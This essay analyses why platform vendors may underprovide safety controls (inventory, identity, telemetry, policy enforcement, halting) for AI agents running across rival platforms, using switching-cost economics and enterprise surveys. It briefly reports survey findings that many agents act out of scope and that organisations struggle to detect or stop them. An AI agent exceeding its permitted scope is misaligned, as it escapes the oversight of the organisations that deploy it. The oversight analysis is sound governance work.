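# Why platform vendors underprovide safety controls that work across rival systems

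## Agent controls, switching costs and what undersupply means

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as reading mail, changing records, placing orders or moving money. Companies build and run agents on platforms, whose vendors include cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, makers of business software such as Salesforce, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the consulting firm BCG, each platform has its own tools for building agents and, by default, its own governance. A native control is a safety control that a vendor supplies for agents on its own platform.

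Many companies now run agents on platforms from two or more vendors, an arrangement called a multi-vendor deployment, and native controls cover only part of what happens there. It is unclear whether vendors have reason to supply controls that work across rival platforms. Vendors may withhold such controls because they make it easier for customers to leave, or may find them profitable to sell. Independent firms may supply what the vendors do not. There may also be too few buyers for any seller, because some of the harm from a badly supervised agent falls on people who had no part in buying the agent.

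### One claim, three platforms

An insurer might handle small claims with three agents, each on a different platform. The agent on platform A reads each claim as it arrives by email and passes on the details. The agent on platform B updates the customer record and opens a claim number. The agent on platform C pays any open claim below a fixed limit, but never pays the same claim number twice. A customer emails a claim for a broken windscreen, hears nothing, and sends it again the next day with a photograph. The agent on A passes on both messages, the agent on B opens two claim numbers, and the agent on C pays both. Each platform's log shows only permitted steps, so the double payment is visible only when the logs are combined.

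A better check for duplicates on platform B would have caught this fault. But the insurer can't rely on such checks in general, because the fact that makes a step wrong is often recorded on a different platform from the step. To find and then prevent such faults, its staff need five things, each of which depends on every platform involved.

They need an inventory, a current list of all agents. According to IBM, a good registry records each agent's purpose, owner, data access, model version and status. The research firm Gartner (2026) puts a central inventory second in its six steps for managing agents, after setting the rules. Each platform has to expose a complete list, including any agent that someone in the claims department built last week without telling anyone, and has to report when agents appear or disappear. If platform B gives only a partial list, the insurer can't tell from its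 own inventory that agents are missing.

They also need to know which agent acted (identity) and what it was allowed to do (permissions). If the agent on C pays under a finance employee's login, the log will show the employee as the payer. This kind of misattribution is common. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes the security company's survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners, 53% of whom said their logs recorded agent activity under a developer's identity or access token. Every platform must give each agent its own identity, pass that identity along when one agent calls another, and disclose the agent's permissions.

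Telemetry is the record a system emits about what it did. Even with three complete logs, the insurer still has to be able to join them. The two claim numbers differ, so all the platforms would have to record something else in common, such as the policy number and the date of the damage, along with reliable times. Two in five organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey could not reconstruct what an agent had done. Answers on this subject depend heavily on how the question is worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers claimed visibility into how AI systems reach their data, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

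Telemetry can only help after the second payment has been made. To prevent that payment, the insurer needs policy enforcement, which applies a rule such as "pay once per loss" at the moment of payment. Platform C would have to pause the payment, send the details to a check that also draws on records from A and B, and follow the result. Most organisations do not work this way even on a single platform. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, for Cequence Security. Only 34.2% evaluated an agent's authority when it was about to act. Others relied on periodic reviews, inherited access or standing permissions like the one the insurer's paying agent had.

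Last, the staff must be able to stop an agent, which means suspending it, revoking its credentials and dealing with work already under way. If the insurer halts only the agent on C, the other two go on filling the queue, and C pays the whole backlog when it restarts. So every platform has to accept an outside order to halt and confirm that it has carried out the order. In the EMA survey, 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automatic means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Similarly, the Palo Alto Networks figures show that 60% of organisations still needed manual intervention to revoke access for non-human identities.

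All these figures describe whole organisations and don't isolate failures between platforms. A firm with a single platform can do badly on every one of them.

Some of the five functions require more of a vendor than others. Sharing a list or a log means giving away information, while accepting an outside order to block or halt means giving another company's software power over the vendor's own product. A control may therefore perform one function well and fail at another. For example, a gateway through which the insurer's systems exchange data might be able to block a payment order from the agent on C but not to switch that agent off.

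### How common the problem is

Economists call using several platforms at once multi-homing. The best current figure for agents comes from a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 85% of the 107 enterprises surveyed used two or more orchestration tools (software for building and coordinating agents), 64% used three, and 15% used one.

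The sample is small, and 85% probably overstates the share of enterprises with agents running on rival vendors' platforms, because the count includes developer kits as well as full platforms. Microsoft's tools appeared at 70% of the enterprises and OpenAI's kit at 68%, so at least 38% had both, though this figure also counts OpenAI's kit as a platform.

Other measures point in the same direction. Box's *Change* (2026), part of the software company's own survey report, gives an average of about 3.3 AI tools per respondent, though a tool need not be an agent platform. Salesforce, which sells software for connecting systems, surveyed enterprises and found that 36% of their agents were ready-made by software suppliers, 34% came embedded in enterprise platforms, and 30% were custom-built in house, according to a summary by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). An organisation with that mix would find it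 hard to stay with one vendor.

Figures on how many organisations can list all their agents vary much more. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* gives the inventory results of the EMA survey. According to Cequence, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, ran a survey funded by Token Security and an earlier one funded by Strata Identity. IBM's figure comes from its own research institute. Cequence, Token Security, Strata Identity and IBM, which paid for this research, all sell products for controlling agents or their identities, and gain if buyers worry.

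| Who ran it, and who paid | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, for Cequence Security (SecurityInfoWatch) | 202; published August 2026 | 53% have an automated central inventory, 18% a manual one, 28% only a partial view |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418; January 2026 | 68% are highly confident in their visibility; 82% found unknown agents in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata Identity | 285; September and October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time registry, 32% keep records that are not real-time, 8% have none |
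| IBM's research institute, for IBM | IBM quotes no sample size | 18% keep a current and complete inventory |

Much of the gap between 18% and 53% probably comes from the wording, since an automated inventory process can miss agents and so fall short of the stricter standard, "current and complete". EMA's headline figure of 47% who cannot reliably list their agents combines firms with manual lists and firms with partial views, but a careful firm's manual list may well be complete. IBM's 18% has a different weakness, because Dubai Future Foundation and IBM's *AI in Motion* (2026) gives the same percentage for a complete "AI inventory", which covers more than agents. The 82% who found unknown agents include some firms that found them because they had started to look properly.

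Surveys suggest that between a fifth and a half of organisations can list all their agents. The share may be lower among firms that use several vendors, but the surveys on multi-homing and on inventory drew different samples, so one cannot combine them to find out. Salesforce's survey put the average at 12 agents per enterprise, but such averages are somewhat doubtful because respondents can count only the agents they know about.

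### What ties a buyer to a supplier

A switching cost is what a buyer must spend or give up to move from one supplier to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment that a customer makes for one particular seller and would have to repeat for a new one. Its examples include moving a bank account and learning a different software package. If two suppliers' products are worth the same to the insurer and switching costs it *s*, its current supplier can charge up to *s* more than the rival over the life of the contract before the insurer gains by leaving. Within that range the insurer is locked in, meaning its supplier can charge more or serve it worse without losing the sale. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) points out that where switching costs are high, a vendor's installed base (the customers it already has) is a valuable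 asset, because those customers will find it costly to leave.

An oversight setup creates switching costs of its own. Suppose the insurer has bought an agent control plane, which is software that lists, watches and restricts all of an organisation's agents from one place, and now wants to change to another supplier's. Five parts of the setup stand in the way:

- Policies. Staff have written the rule against double payment, and perhaps hundreds of others, in the old supplier's format. They must rewrite and retest each one.
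- Log history. Auditors want past records, and staff use them to judge what normal behaviour looks like. If an export loses the links between records, the insurer starts again without a baseline.
- Agent identities. Every system that trusts the paying agent's old identity must learn to trust a new one. An oversight here either stops payments or leaves an old credential working.
- Approval workflows. The chain of people who sign off unusual claims exists as settings in the old product.
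- Staff skills. The people who run the system know its screens, its alerts and its false alarms.

BCG describes a large biopharmaceutical company that planned a 12-month programme to bring its hundreds of agents under one control plane. Changing supplier later would take less work, because decisions about who owns which agent carry over, but it would still be a sizeable project.

Lock-in does not have to hurt the buyer over the whole relationship. In the simplest models that Farrell and Klemperer survey, sellers compete so hard for new customers that the early discounts make up for the high prices later. Farrell and Klemperer judge that buyers usually do worse than this, partly because contracts tend to cover the present and leave later terms open. For example, an insurer that signs up for an agent platform this year has probably not agreed what it will pay for log exports in three years.

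Multi-homing gives customers only limited protection against switching costs. The insurer already has three vendors, but this does not lower the cost of moving its payment agent from C to A. In VentureBeat's survey, about two-thirds of respondents said they planned to change platforms within a year, which suggests that switching costs are still modest or that many of these plans are not firm. The products are young, and customers take time to build up the policies and log history that make it hard to leave.

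Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs from shopping costs, which are the costs of using different suppliers for different goods in the same period. Running A, B and C side by side has a shopping cost. Much of it is oversight, since the customer has three consoles, three sets of rules and logs that someone must reconcile. A control that works across all three platforms lowers that cost. Its effect on the cost of leaving a supplier depends on how the control is built and who owns it.

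### Compatibility, reach and portability

Two products are compatible if a customer can use them together without extra expense or loss. The economic literature covers two relevant kinds of compatibility: between rival products, which lets customers combine or swap them, and between a product and another firm's add-ons or services. Klemperer mentions allegations that IBM and Microsoft deliberately obstructed compatibility between rivals. His examples for add-ons and services are Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other makers' blades would not fit, and Kodak, which tried to keep independent repair firms from servicing its photocopiers.

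For the insurer, compatibility among rivals would mean that platform C accepts a halt order from a control plane sold by platform A's vendor. Compatibility with add-ons would mean that C lets a monitoring firm with no platform of its own read C's logs. Both could use the same technical interface, but the commercial stakes for C's vendor differ because A's vendor would like to host the payment agent itself, while the monitoring firm could not.

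Reach is the extent to which a control can monitor, restrict or stop agents on rival platforms. Portability is the extent to which a buyer can take policies, logs and agent identities to another supplier of controls. The two are easily confused because vendors use words like "open" and "cross-platform" for either.

Suppose the insurer buys the control plane of platform A's vendor, and it works well. Its reach is long, since it lists the agents on all three platforms, joins their logs, blocks the second windscreen payment and can halt the agent on C. But the rules exist only in the vendor's format, the vendor stores the joined history, and the vendor's directory issues the identities. The insurer can now replace A's rivals, such as platform C, fairly easily, because the rules and history would stay in place. Leaving A's vendor has become harder, because the insurer would have to rebuild its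 oversight of all three platforms.

Current products allow this outcome. In *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, Dunlap finds that vendors have generally adopted or endorsed two shared protocols, MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other. But she writes that the control planes above that layer "remain proprietary and competitive". The shared protocols help with reach, but they don't help customers move a rulebook or log archive from one control plane to another.

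Conversely, Platform B might keep its rules and logs in an open format that any supplier could import, but accept no outside instructions about its agents. The insurer could then leave B and take its rules and logs with it, but while it stayed, it could not use its central console to stop an agent there.

### When too little is too little

Cross-platform oversight is undersupplied when the total benefit of a little more, to everyone affected, would exceed its cost. Let *x* be the amount of oversight, b_i(*x*) the benefit to person *i* of a little more, and c(*x*) the cost of that addition. The right amount, *x*\*, is where the sum of all the b_i equals c. Because benefits shrink as coverage grows, any amount below *x*\* is undersupply. "A little more" might mean covering one more platform or adding one more function, such as halting agents that the control could previously only watch.

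Some invented figures show why a product's absence doesn't prove that it is undersupplied. Suppose a control that joins the insurer's three platforms would cost $100,000 a year to provide, and would save the insurer $60,000 and its customers and other outsiders $20,000. The total benefit is less than the cost, so nobody supplies the control and nobody should. If the outsiders' benefit were $70,000 instead, the total would be $130,000 and the control would be worth having, but the insurer would still pay no more than $60,000. Klemperer describes a similar shortfall for products that become more useful as more people adopt them, where too few people adopt because prices usually don't reflect each adopter's benefit to the others.

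Undersupply can also start with the seller. Suppose the insurer itself gains $130,000 from better oversight, and the vendor expects to lose $50,000 in profit because the control makes it easier for its customers to leave. The vendor will then want at least $150,000, so the sale fails. The vendor's customers keep the money it loses, so the lost profit is not a cost to society. An insurer that foresaw this gain could offer to pay for it, and the sale would go through. Any argument that vendors withhold controls therefore has to explain why that bargain fails.

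The three cases look the same from outside because no product exists in any of them. Telling them apart therefore requires evidence on what buyers want, and that evidence is mixed. Respondents to VentureBeat's survey most often named monitoring and debugging (31%) and the enforcement of security and permissions (30%) as their largest area of spending. In the survey that Zorz reports, respondents named their two main controls, and about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the smallest share for any option.

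Buyers may also misjudge what they need. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into their agents, and 82% had recently found agents they did not know about, so at least half were in both groups. A firm that overestimates how much it can see will offer too little for a control that would reveal what it is missing, so its low offer is poor evidence that the control isn't worth the cost.

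How a vendor treats existing controls is better evidence of its motives than the absence of controls. Suppose platform C has an interface that lets outsiders read its logs, and its vendor closes the interface or starts charging rivals more than others to use it. The cost of building the interface could not explain that change, though security concerns or the cost of support might.

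## The view that vendors hold back controls that make leaving easier

A vendor can lose money on a control that its customers want if the control also makes it easier for them to leave. If C's vendor kept rules in a format that other suppliers' products can read and exported complete logs, it could spare the insurer much of the work of moving its payment agent elsewhere. But the insurer could then leave more easily, so the vendor would have to treat it better to keep it. On this view, this is why vendors leave such controls out, even where customers would pay more for them than they cost to build.

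The argument applies mainly to portability and only partly to reach. A vendor's own console can watch rivals' agents without making that vendor easier to leave. But if C's vendor lets A's console halt agents on C, the insurer can move work from C to A more easily, because A's console already holds the insurer's rules.

### Low prices first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer start from a model with two periods, two identical sellers and one customer, who must pay *s* to switch sellers. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and neither seller can commit in advance to a second-period price. In the second period the rival won't price below its own cost, so the current seller can charge just under c₂ + *s*. Both sellers can foresee this, so they bid for the customer until the first-period price falls to c₁ − *s*.

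If serving the insurer costs the vendor $200,000 in each period and switching would cost the insurer $100,000, the insurer pays $100,000 in the first period and $300,000 in the second. With no switching cost it would pay $200,000 in each, so lock-in changes when it pays but not the $400,000 total. Portable controls that cut the switching cost to $60,000 would change the prices to $140,000 and $260,000, with the same total. The vendor would give up $40,000 of later profit but save $40,000 on the introductory discount. In this model, a vendor therefore has no reason to withhold portable controls from a customer it has yet to win.

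The case for withholding depends on how real markets differ from the model, and Farrell and Klemperer list several differences. Very low introductory prices can attract customers who take the bargain and then stop buying, which limits how low a seller will go. Sellers may spend their expected profits on advertising and marketing, which leaves customers worse off even if sellers end up no richer. A seller may also have too little cash, or be too averse to risk, to offer large discounts now in return for later profits.

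They add that a price agreement doesn't protect locked-in customers from low quality if future quality is hard to write into a contract. Low quality may be the more serious problem for oversight, because the insurer would notice a 30% price rise at once but might take a year to notice that alerts were arriving later or that the log export no longer covered new features.

Lock-in also weakens competition between sellers. A seller with many locked-in customers, which Farrell and Klemperer call a "fat cat", gains more from charging them a high price than from cutting its price to attract new ones, if it has to charge everyone the same price. Its rivals can then charge more too. They also have a reason not to take its customers, because with fewer locked-in customers it would compete harder for new ones later.

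They conclude from models of this kind that switching costs usually raise profits, and that firms "probably seek incompatibility too often". They admit that they know of no convincing field evidence on profits, only a supporting laboratory experiment. There is better evidence that switching costs keep customers from leaving. One study they cite found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons for the choice.

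### A product worth more than it costs

A vendor can gain financially by withholding portable controls. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* cites a result from network economics that the value of a customer base should equal its customers' total switching costs. If a hypothetical vendor has 1,000 customers, and each would have to spend $100,000 to switch, including $40,000 to rebuild controls, its customer base should be worth $100 million. Portable controls would cut that to $60 million.

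Suppose portable controls are also worth $25,000 to each customer in daily use, because staff could search the logs and reuse the rules in other products. The vendor can charge the full amount, and development costs $5 million.

| Effect on the vendor of supplying portable controls | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales, 1,000 × $25,000 | +$25 million |
| Development | −$5 million |
| Lock-in profit given up, 1,000 × $40,000 | up to −$40 million |
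| Total | as low as −$20 million |

So the vendor withholds a product that is worth $25 million to its customers and costs $5 million to make. Customers would keep the $40 million that the vendor would lose by offering it, so withholding it costs the two sides together $20 million, before counting any harm to outsiders that better oversight would prevent.

The vendor loses the full $40 million only if it would otherwise have turned the whole rebuilding cost into higher prices or worse service. If it would have captured less than half of that cost, for example because its contracts cap price rises at renewal, it gains more from selling the controls than it loses, so it supplies them.

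Any such argument also has to rule out a bargain between the vendor and its customers. Each customer could gain up to $65,000, with $25,000 from using the control and $40,000 from lower prices later. The vendor needs $45,000 per customer to cover its lost profit and development costs. Both sides would be better off at a price of $55,000, so it's not obvious why the vendor doesn't charge that for the control.

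Most of that price would pay for protection from future price rises, which the customer has little assurance of getting. The vendor could change the export format a year later or let it fall behind the product, and it is hard to write a contract that prevents this. The customer also has to guess what lock-in will cost, while the vendor knows its own pricing plans. And pricing the freedom to leave would show customers roughly what the vendor expects to earn from those who stay. These obstacles are plausible, but nobody has measured them for agent platforms. They probably matter less to a large bank, which can insist on export terms, than to a small insurer, which has to take the standard contract.

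### Buyers who see lock-in coming

Now let the 1,000 customers be new buyers who foresee the lock-in and demand a share of its profit as a discount when they sign. If the controls are portable, there is less lock-in to compensate for, so they accept a smaller discount. Portability then costs the vendor only the part of the $40 million that it would have kept:

lost profit = (1 − share) × $40 million

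The vendor supplies the control only if the $20 million it makes on the product exceeds the profit it gives up, which happens once the share buyers demand passes one half. If buyers demand 60%, the vendor gives up $16 million to gain $20 million, so it supplies the control. It would give up $24 million if they demanded 40%, so it withholds the control in that case. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, competition pushes the share to 100%.

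This argument fails for existing customers. However shrewd they were when they signed, their price already included whatever discount they could win. The vendor can't take that discount back by making the controls portable now, so it would save nothing and lose the full $40 million.

If the vendor sold portable controls only to new customers, existing customers would ask for the same software. Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers risk antagonising their regular customers when they favour new ones. If the vendor has to offer the controls to everyone or no one, its profit from new customers must cover its loss on existing ones. It loses $20 million on its 1,000 existing customers, including the cost of development. If new customers demand the whole lock-in profit, each brings in $25,000 with no further loss, so the vendor needs 800 of them. If they demand only half, each adds $5,000 and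 the vendor needs 4,000. If they demand less than 37.5%, each one adds to the loss and no number is enough.

A vendor that expects its customer base to multiply therefore has reason to offer portable controls early, provided the new customers bargain hard, while a mature vendor has little reason to. Many of the companies in VentureBeat's survey planned to change platforms soon, so many buyers may still be able to bargain. But many agents come embedded in business software that companies have used for years. A company that already depends on a vendor for its sales records is in a weak position to demand a discount when it adds that vendor's agents.

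### Large vendors and small ones

Some vendors have more to lose from compatibility than others. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studies products that become more useful as more people use them, a property economists call a network effect. Agent platforms probably have this property, since a popular platform attracts more connectors and more staff who know how to run it.

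In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers pay more for a product they expect many people to use. If the products don't work together, a seller that buyers expect to dominate can charge more, and so it does come to dominate. If all the products work together, every user adds to the value of every product, and the sellers end up with equal sales. A seller with a large network or a strong reputation thus gives up an advantage by agreeing to compatibility, and Katz and Shapiro find that such sellers tend to oppose it even when it would raise total welfare. Sellers with small networks tend to favour compatibility, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

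Even sellers of equal size want too little compatibility. In the same model, two sellers that each sell *x* units each earn a profit of *x*², and buyers together gain (2*x*)²/2, which equals the two profits combined. The sellers therefore collect half of whatever compatibility adds. If compatibility would add $10 million and cost $6 million, it would be worth having, but the sellers would refuse because they would get only $5 million between them. The share is exactly half because the model uses a simple demand curve, but sellers will undervalue compatibility whenever buyers keep part of the gain.

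Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), in *Avoiding market dominance*, asked whether compatibility can last. In each period of their model, two sellers decide whether to propose compatibility, which takes effect only if both do, and then set prices. Customers come and go partly at random, so one seller's installed base can grow larger than the other's. In the numerical solutions, sellers with similar installed bases choose compatibility because it brings more customers into the market. If the gap grows, the larger seller may end compatibility. The smaller one then cuts its prices to close the gap, until both want compatibility again. This keeps the products compatible in the long run, as long as network effects are not too strong.

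That result is more hopeful for agent platforms than Katz and Shapiro's. Microsoft's tools and OpenAI's developer kit were almost equally common in VentureBeat's survey, so both vendors might gain from compatibility. But trying out a developer kit ties a company to a vendor much less than running its payments on a platform does, so the survey may be a poor measure of each vendor's installed base of committed customers. Chen and colleagues also assume that customers consider only the current period and that sellers can change compatibility at no cost.

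The rule that both sides must consent fits the reach of controls across platforms better than it fits their portability. Platform C has to agree before platform A's console can halt C's agents, but any vendor can publish its own rule format without asking anyone. A small vendor that does so makes it easier for its own customers to leave. It would prefer that the large vendor publish its format too, but cannot force it to.

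### Security features that tie customers

Vendors can also make leaving harder through the security features they add. Anderson reported in 2001 that some printer makers had begun to build in a cryptographic check for their own toner cartridges. The printer would quietly drop from 1,200 dots per inch to 300 if it held another brand's cartridge. Such a check protects the maker's cartridge sales but does not protect the printer's owner.

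Anderson's example of Microsoft Passport is closer to the control of agents. Passport let people use one login for many websites, and about 40 million people already had it. Participating sites sent visitors to a central Microsoft server, which confirmed their identity. The sites could not use their own authentication servers, and Passport relied on a proprietary variant of the existing Kerberos protocol. Users found it convenient, but the sites came to depend on Microsoft as their only supplier. Anderson concludes that Passport was less a security product than a bid to control the markets for web servers and shopping data. However, he infers this from the design, and a central server also has ordinary engineering advantages.

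An agent platform's identity service could have the same two effects. It helps the insurer tell which agent made a payment, but each additional system that relies on its identities makes the platform harder to leave.

Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that a platform vendor provides little security while it is building its market position, because it needs software developers and strict security gets in their way. Once it is dominant, it adds more security than customers need, in a form that ties them to the vendor. If agent platforms follow the same pattern, a vendor's openness in these early years is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

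American cable television is an extreme example. Cable operators scramble the channels that customers pay extra for. When they went digital in the 1990s, the set-top box and the control equipment at the operator's site, called the headend, had to authenticate each other before the box would unscramble anything. The two main suppliers, Motorola and Scientific-Atlanta, used different methods. Next TV's *Downloadable Conditional Access* puts the number of headends at roughly 10,000 and the number of cable customers at more than 70 million. The suppliers made their money on the boxes, and their headend equipment secured those sales. Newcomers often had a cheaper or more powerful box, according to Next TV's *Unscrambling Conditional Access, Encryption*, but the encryption soon became an obstacle.

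Accounts differ on whether the operators anticipated lock-in. Anderson and Moore, summarising a case history of the industry, write that operators could largely negotiate compensation for the direct costs of lock-in when they chose a supplier. According to the Next TV column, either nobody was thinking about lock-in at the time or the rush to launch digital packages won out. Even if the operators got discounts, the outcome was poor. Anderson and Moore report that neither supplier had enough incentive on its own to improve its platform, that innovation suffered, and that cable fell behind the internet. A discount can compensate a buyer for higher prices it expects, but it does not produce the improvements that newcomers would have made. For agents, firms that can't connect to the platforms might have offered better ways to detect a double payment. The comparison is limited because cable had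 only two main suppliers, while agent platforms have many more.

### Models in which lock-in lowers prices

Not all economists accept that switching costs are good for sellers. *Costlier switching strengthens competition even without advertising* (Heinsalu, 2021) reviews models by Dubé and colleagues and by Cabral in which sellers compete indefinitely. In these models, high switching costs raise prices, but moderate ones lead to lower prices than none at all, because sellers gain more by cutting prices to win customers than by charging existing customers more.

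Heinsalu's own model goes further, because its sellers want switching to be easy. Each customer buys at most once, and learns at the first seller which product suits them and what every seller charges. If switching gets harder, some customers give up and buy nothing. Under fairly mild conditions, the remaining demand leads sellers to cut prices, and their profits fall. A preference for easy switching would explain why car dealers set up next to each other.

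An insurer that avoids AI agents because it fears being locked into one vendor would fit this model quite well, and a vendor might win it over with portable controls. But the model describes infrequent purchases, whereas a company pays for an agent platform every year. The models by Dubé and Cabral come closer, though nobody has estimated whether agent platforms' switching costs are moderate or high as those models define them.

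Low average prices would not disprove this view. A vendor may charge new customers little because it expects to keep them, which gives it a strong reason to protect the lock-in that will repay the discount. The view would be weaker if vendors did not charge locked-in customers more. That can happen when a vendor has to set a single price for everyone and cares mostly about newcomers. In one such model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, prices are lower the faster the market grows. The vendor in the worked case might then capture less than half of the $40 million, and it would supply the controls. Rapid growth therefore weakens the argument for withholding here too, while it lasts.

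### Agents that do the work of moving

All of this assumes that leaving is expensive, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents will make it cheap. They point out that much of the cost of leaving a payroll or accounting system is labour whose success is easy to check, for example by confirming that the data arrived and the payment went through. Agents can match one system's data format to another's, test the connections, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. They expect switching costs to fall towards zero as the cost of this labour collapses. Their case is theoretical, but the tasks they describe are the kind of software work that agents already do.

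In the worked case, suppose $25,000 of the $40,000 cost of rebuilding controls goes on rewriting and testing rules and approval settings, and agents could do this for $5,000. Rebuilding would then cost $20,000 per customer, and the vendor's potential loss from portable controls would fall to $20 million, the same as its gain from selling them. Any further saving would give the vendor a reason to supply them. But customers would pay less for portable controls if their own agents could do part of the job.

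Catalini and colleagues also say that lock-in will survive where it comes from data that a customer can't export, business partners who refuse to move, regulated audit trails, legal accountability or continuity of compliance. An oversight setup includes many of these. Agents can translate rules and approval settings, but log history moves only if the vendor exports it, and new identities work only once every system involved accepts them.

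Safety rules are also harder to move than records because mistakes are harder to spot. The insurer can count its customer records before and after a move. A mistranslated version of "pay once per loss" might load without errors, pass its tests, and fail months later when someone resubmits a claim with a different date. Someone who understands the rules has to check each one, and there may be hundreds. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. If that's right, moving controls will get cheaper more slowly than moving data, and controls will make up a growing share of what keeps customers from leaving. Catalini and colleagues also advise companies to treat their checking systems and incident records as a defence against competitors.

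Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to respond with rate limits and terms of service against agents that collect data on a user's behalf, though they think such limits will be hard to enforce because agents can imitate a human user. A vendor of agent platforms could similarly limit log exports. Once agents do most of the labour, how hard it is to leave C will depend largely on what C's vendor lets them read.

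## The view that platforms profit from controls that reach rival systems

C's vendor may have good reasons to let outsiders read its logs. An agent is worth more to the insurer if the insurer can supervise it, so better oversight should let the vendor sell more or charge more. On this view, platform vendors will allow or build controls that work across rival systems because they earn more that way.

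### Why a platform's owner wants good add-ons

In *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, Farrell and Weiser (2002) explain the principle behind this view, which they call "internalizing complementary efficiencies" (ICE). In their example, a monopolist sells a game console. If many firms compete to supply games, the selection is worth $100 to each console buyer. If one firm controls all the games, it is worth only $70, because the games are more expensive, worse or less varied. A console maker that let this happen would have to cut its price by $30 or sell fewer consoles, so it has reason to keep the games market competitive.

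That much is easy to accept for a firm that makes only the platform. Farrell and Weiser also describe a stronger version, for a firm that could make the add-ons too. If the console maker took over the games market, it would lose $30 per customer on the console, so it would take over only if it could earn more than that from games. If it could earn only $20, it would leave the market open. And if it could compete alongside the other game makers and raise the value of the selection to $105, it should do so, because it could add the extra $5 to the console's price.

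Controls are an add-on to an agent platform, so on this view C's vendor will open its logs to a monitoring firm that can do the job better, and build its own controls where it can do better. The vendor can also charge less and earn more by selling both than separate firms with market power would, because each of those firms adds its own mark-up and the total price ends up higher than a single seller would choose.

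*Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, gives a similar account of why platforms choose to open up. Third-party access can speed up innovation and bring in complementary products, and some platforms use their openness to stand out from competitors.

### Exceptions to the principle

Farrell and Weiser list eight reasons why even a monopolist might shut out add-ons that would create more value than they cost. Six of these reasons could apply to any control for agents, whether or not it works across platforms.

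| Exception | How it could apply to agent controls |
|---|---|
| Price regulation | If a regulator caps the platform's price, the vendor can't charge more for a better-supervised platform, so it seeks its profit in the controls. |
| Price discrimination | A bank may pay far more than a small firm for detailed logs and fast halts. The vendor can charge it more only if the bank can't buy them elsewhere. |
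| Bargaining problems | An independent firm may not develop a control if it expects the vendor to demand most of the profit in return for access. |
| Management error | Managers may dislike helping an outside firm compete with their own team, even where this would raise total profit. |
| Option value | A vendor may never open its platform because closing it again could bring an antitrust case. |
| Regulatory strategy | A vendor may refuse harmless access for fear that regulators will treat it as a precedent. |

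Price regulation matters little here, since agent vendors set their own prices. Price discrimination is more of a concern. Farrell and Weiser suggest that cable companies had reason to keep streaming video off their own broadband lines because it would have undercut the premium channels on which they earned their largest mark-ups, even though it would have made the lines more valuable. Agent vendors could similarly earn their largest mark-ups on audit logs and halt functions, which would give them reason to keep competing controls off their platforms.

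The loss of option value can stop a vendor from trying openness. In Farrell and Weiser's example, a vendor can earn $10 per customer by keeping the add-ons to itself. Opening the platform would add either $5 or $12 to what each customer will pay, with equal odds. If the vendor could close the platform again after a disappointing result, it would expect $11 from opening, the average of $12 and $10. If it couldn't, it would expect only $8.50, so it stays closed.

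### Controls that also strengthen a rival

The other two exceptions matter more for cross-platform controls. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) restate one as the case where independent add-ons would strengthen a competing platform. A control that works on several platforms strengthens competing platforms almost by definition.

Suppose the insurer could place its payment agent on either A or C, and each vendor's cost is $200,000 a year. The insurer values C at $300,000 and A at $280,000. If A's vendor charges only its cost, the insurer gains $80,000 by choosing A, so C's vendor can charge up to $220,000 and earn $20,000. An independent firm then offers a control that adds $30,000 to the value of any platform that allows it, after subtracting the control's price.

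| Platforms that admit the control | Value of C | Value of A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $300,000 | $280,000 | C's vendor earns $20,000 |
| C only | $330,000 | $280,000 | C's vendor earns $50,000 |
| A only | $300,000 | $310,000 | A's vendor earns $10,000 |
| Both | $330,000 | $310,000 | C's vendor earns $20,000 |

C's vendor would most like to be the only one with the control. But if A's vendor accepts it, C's vendor must do the same or lose the sale. If both accept it, C's vendor earns what it did at the start, and the insurer keeps the whole $30,000. Competition can thus make vendors accept a cross-platform control that brings them no extra profit.

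The result is less favourable if the control helps A more, perhaps because A's native controls are weak. If it adds $40,000 to A and $30,000 to C, C's vendor earns only $10,000 once both platforms have it. C's vendor would still accept the control if A's vendor had already accepted it. But if the independent firm can't survive without access to C's customers, a refusal by C's vendor keeps the control off both platforms and preserves the $20,000. A large vendor may be able to do this, but a small vendor that refuses only makes its own platform less attractive.

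Vendors have more to gain from such a control when the customer would otherwise use no agent. If the insurer valued a poorly supervised agent at $190,000 on C and $170,000 on A, neither vendor could sell to it without a loss. The control would raise those values to $220,000 and $200,000, and C's vendor could then earn $20,000 from the sale. Vendors should therefore be most open to such controls while many companies are still deciding whether to trust agents with important work.

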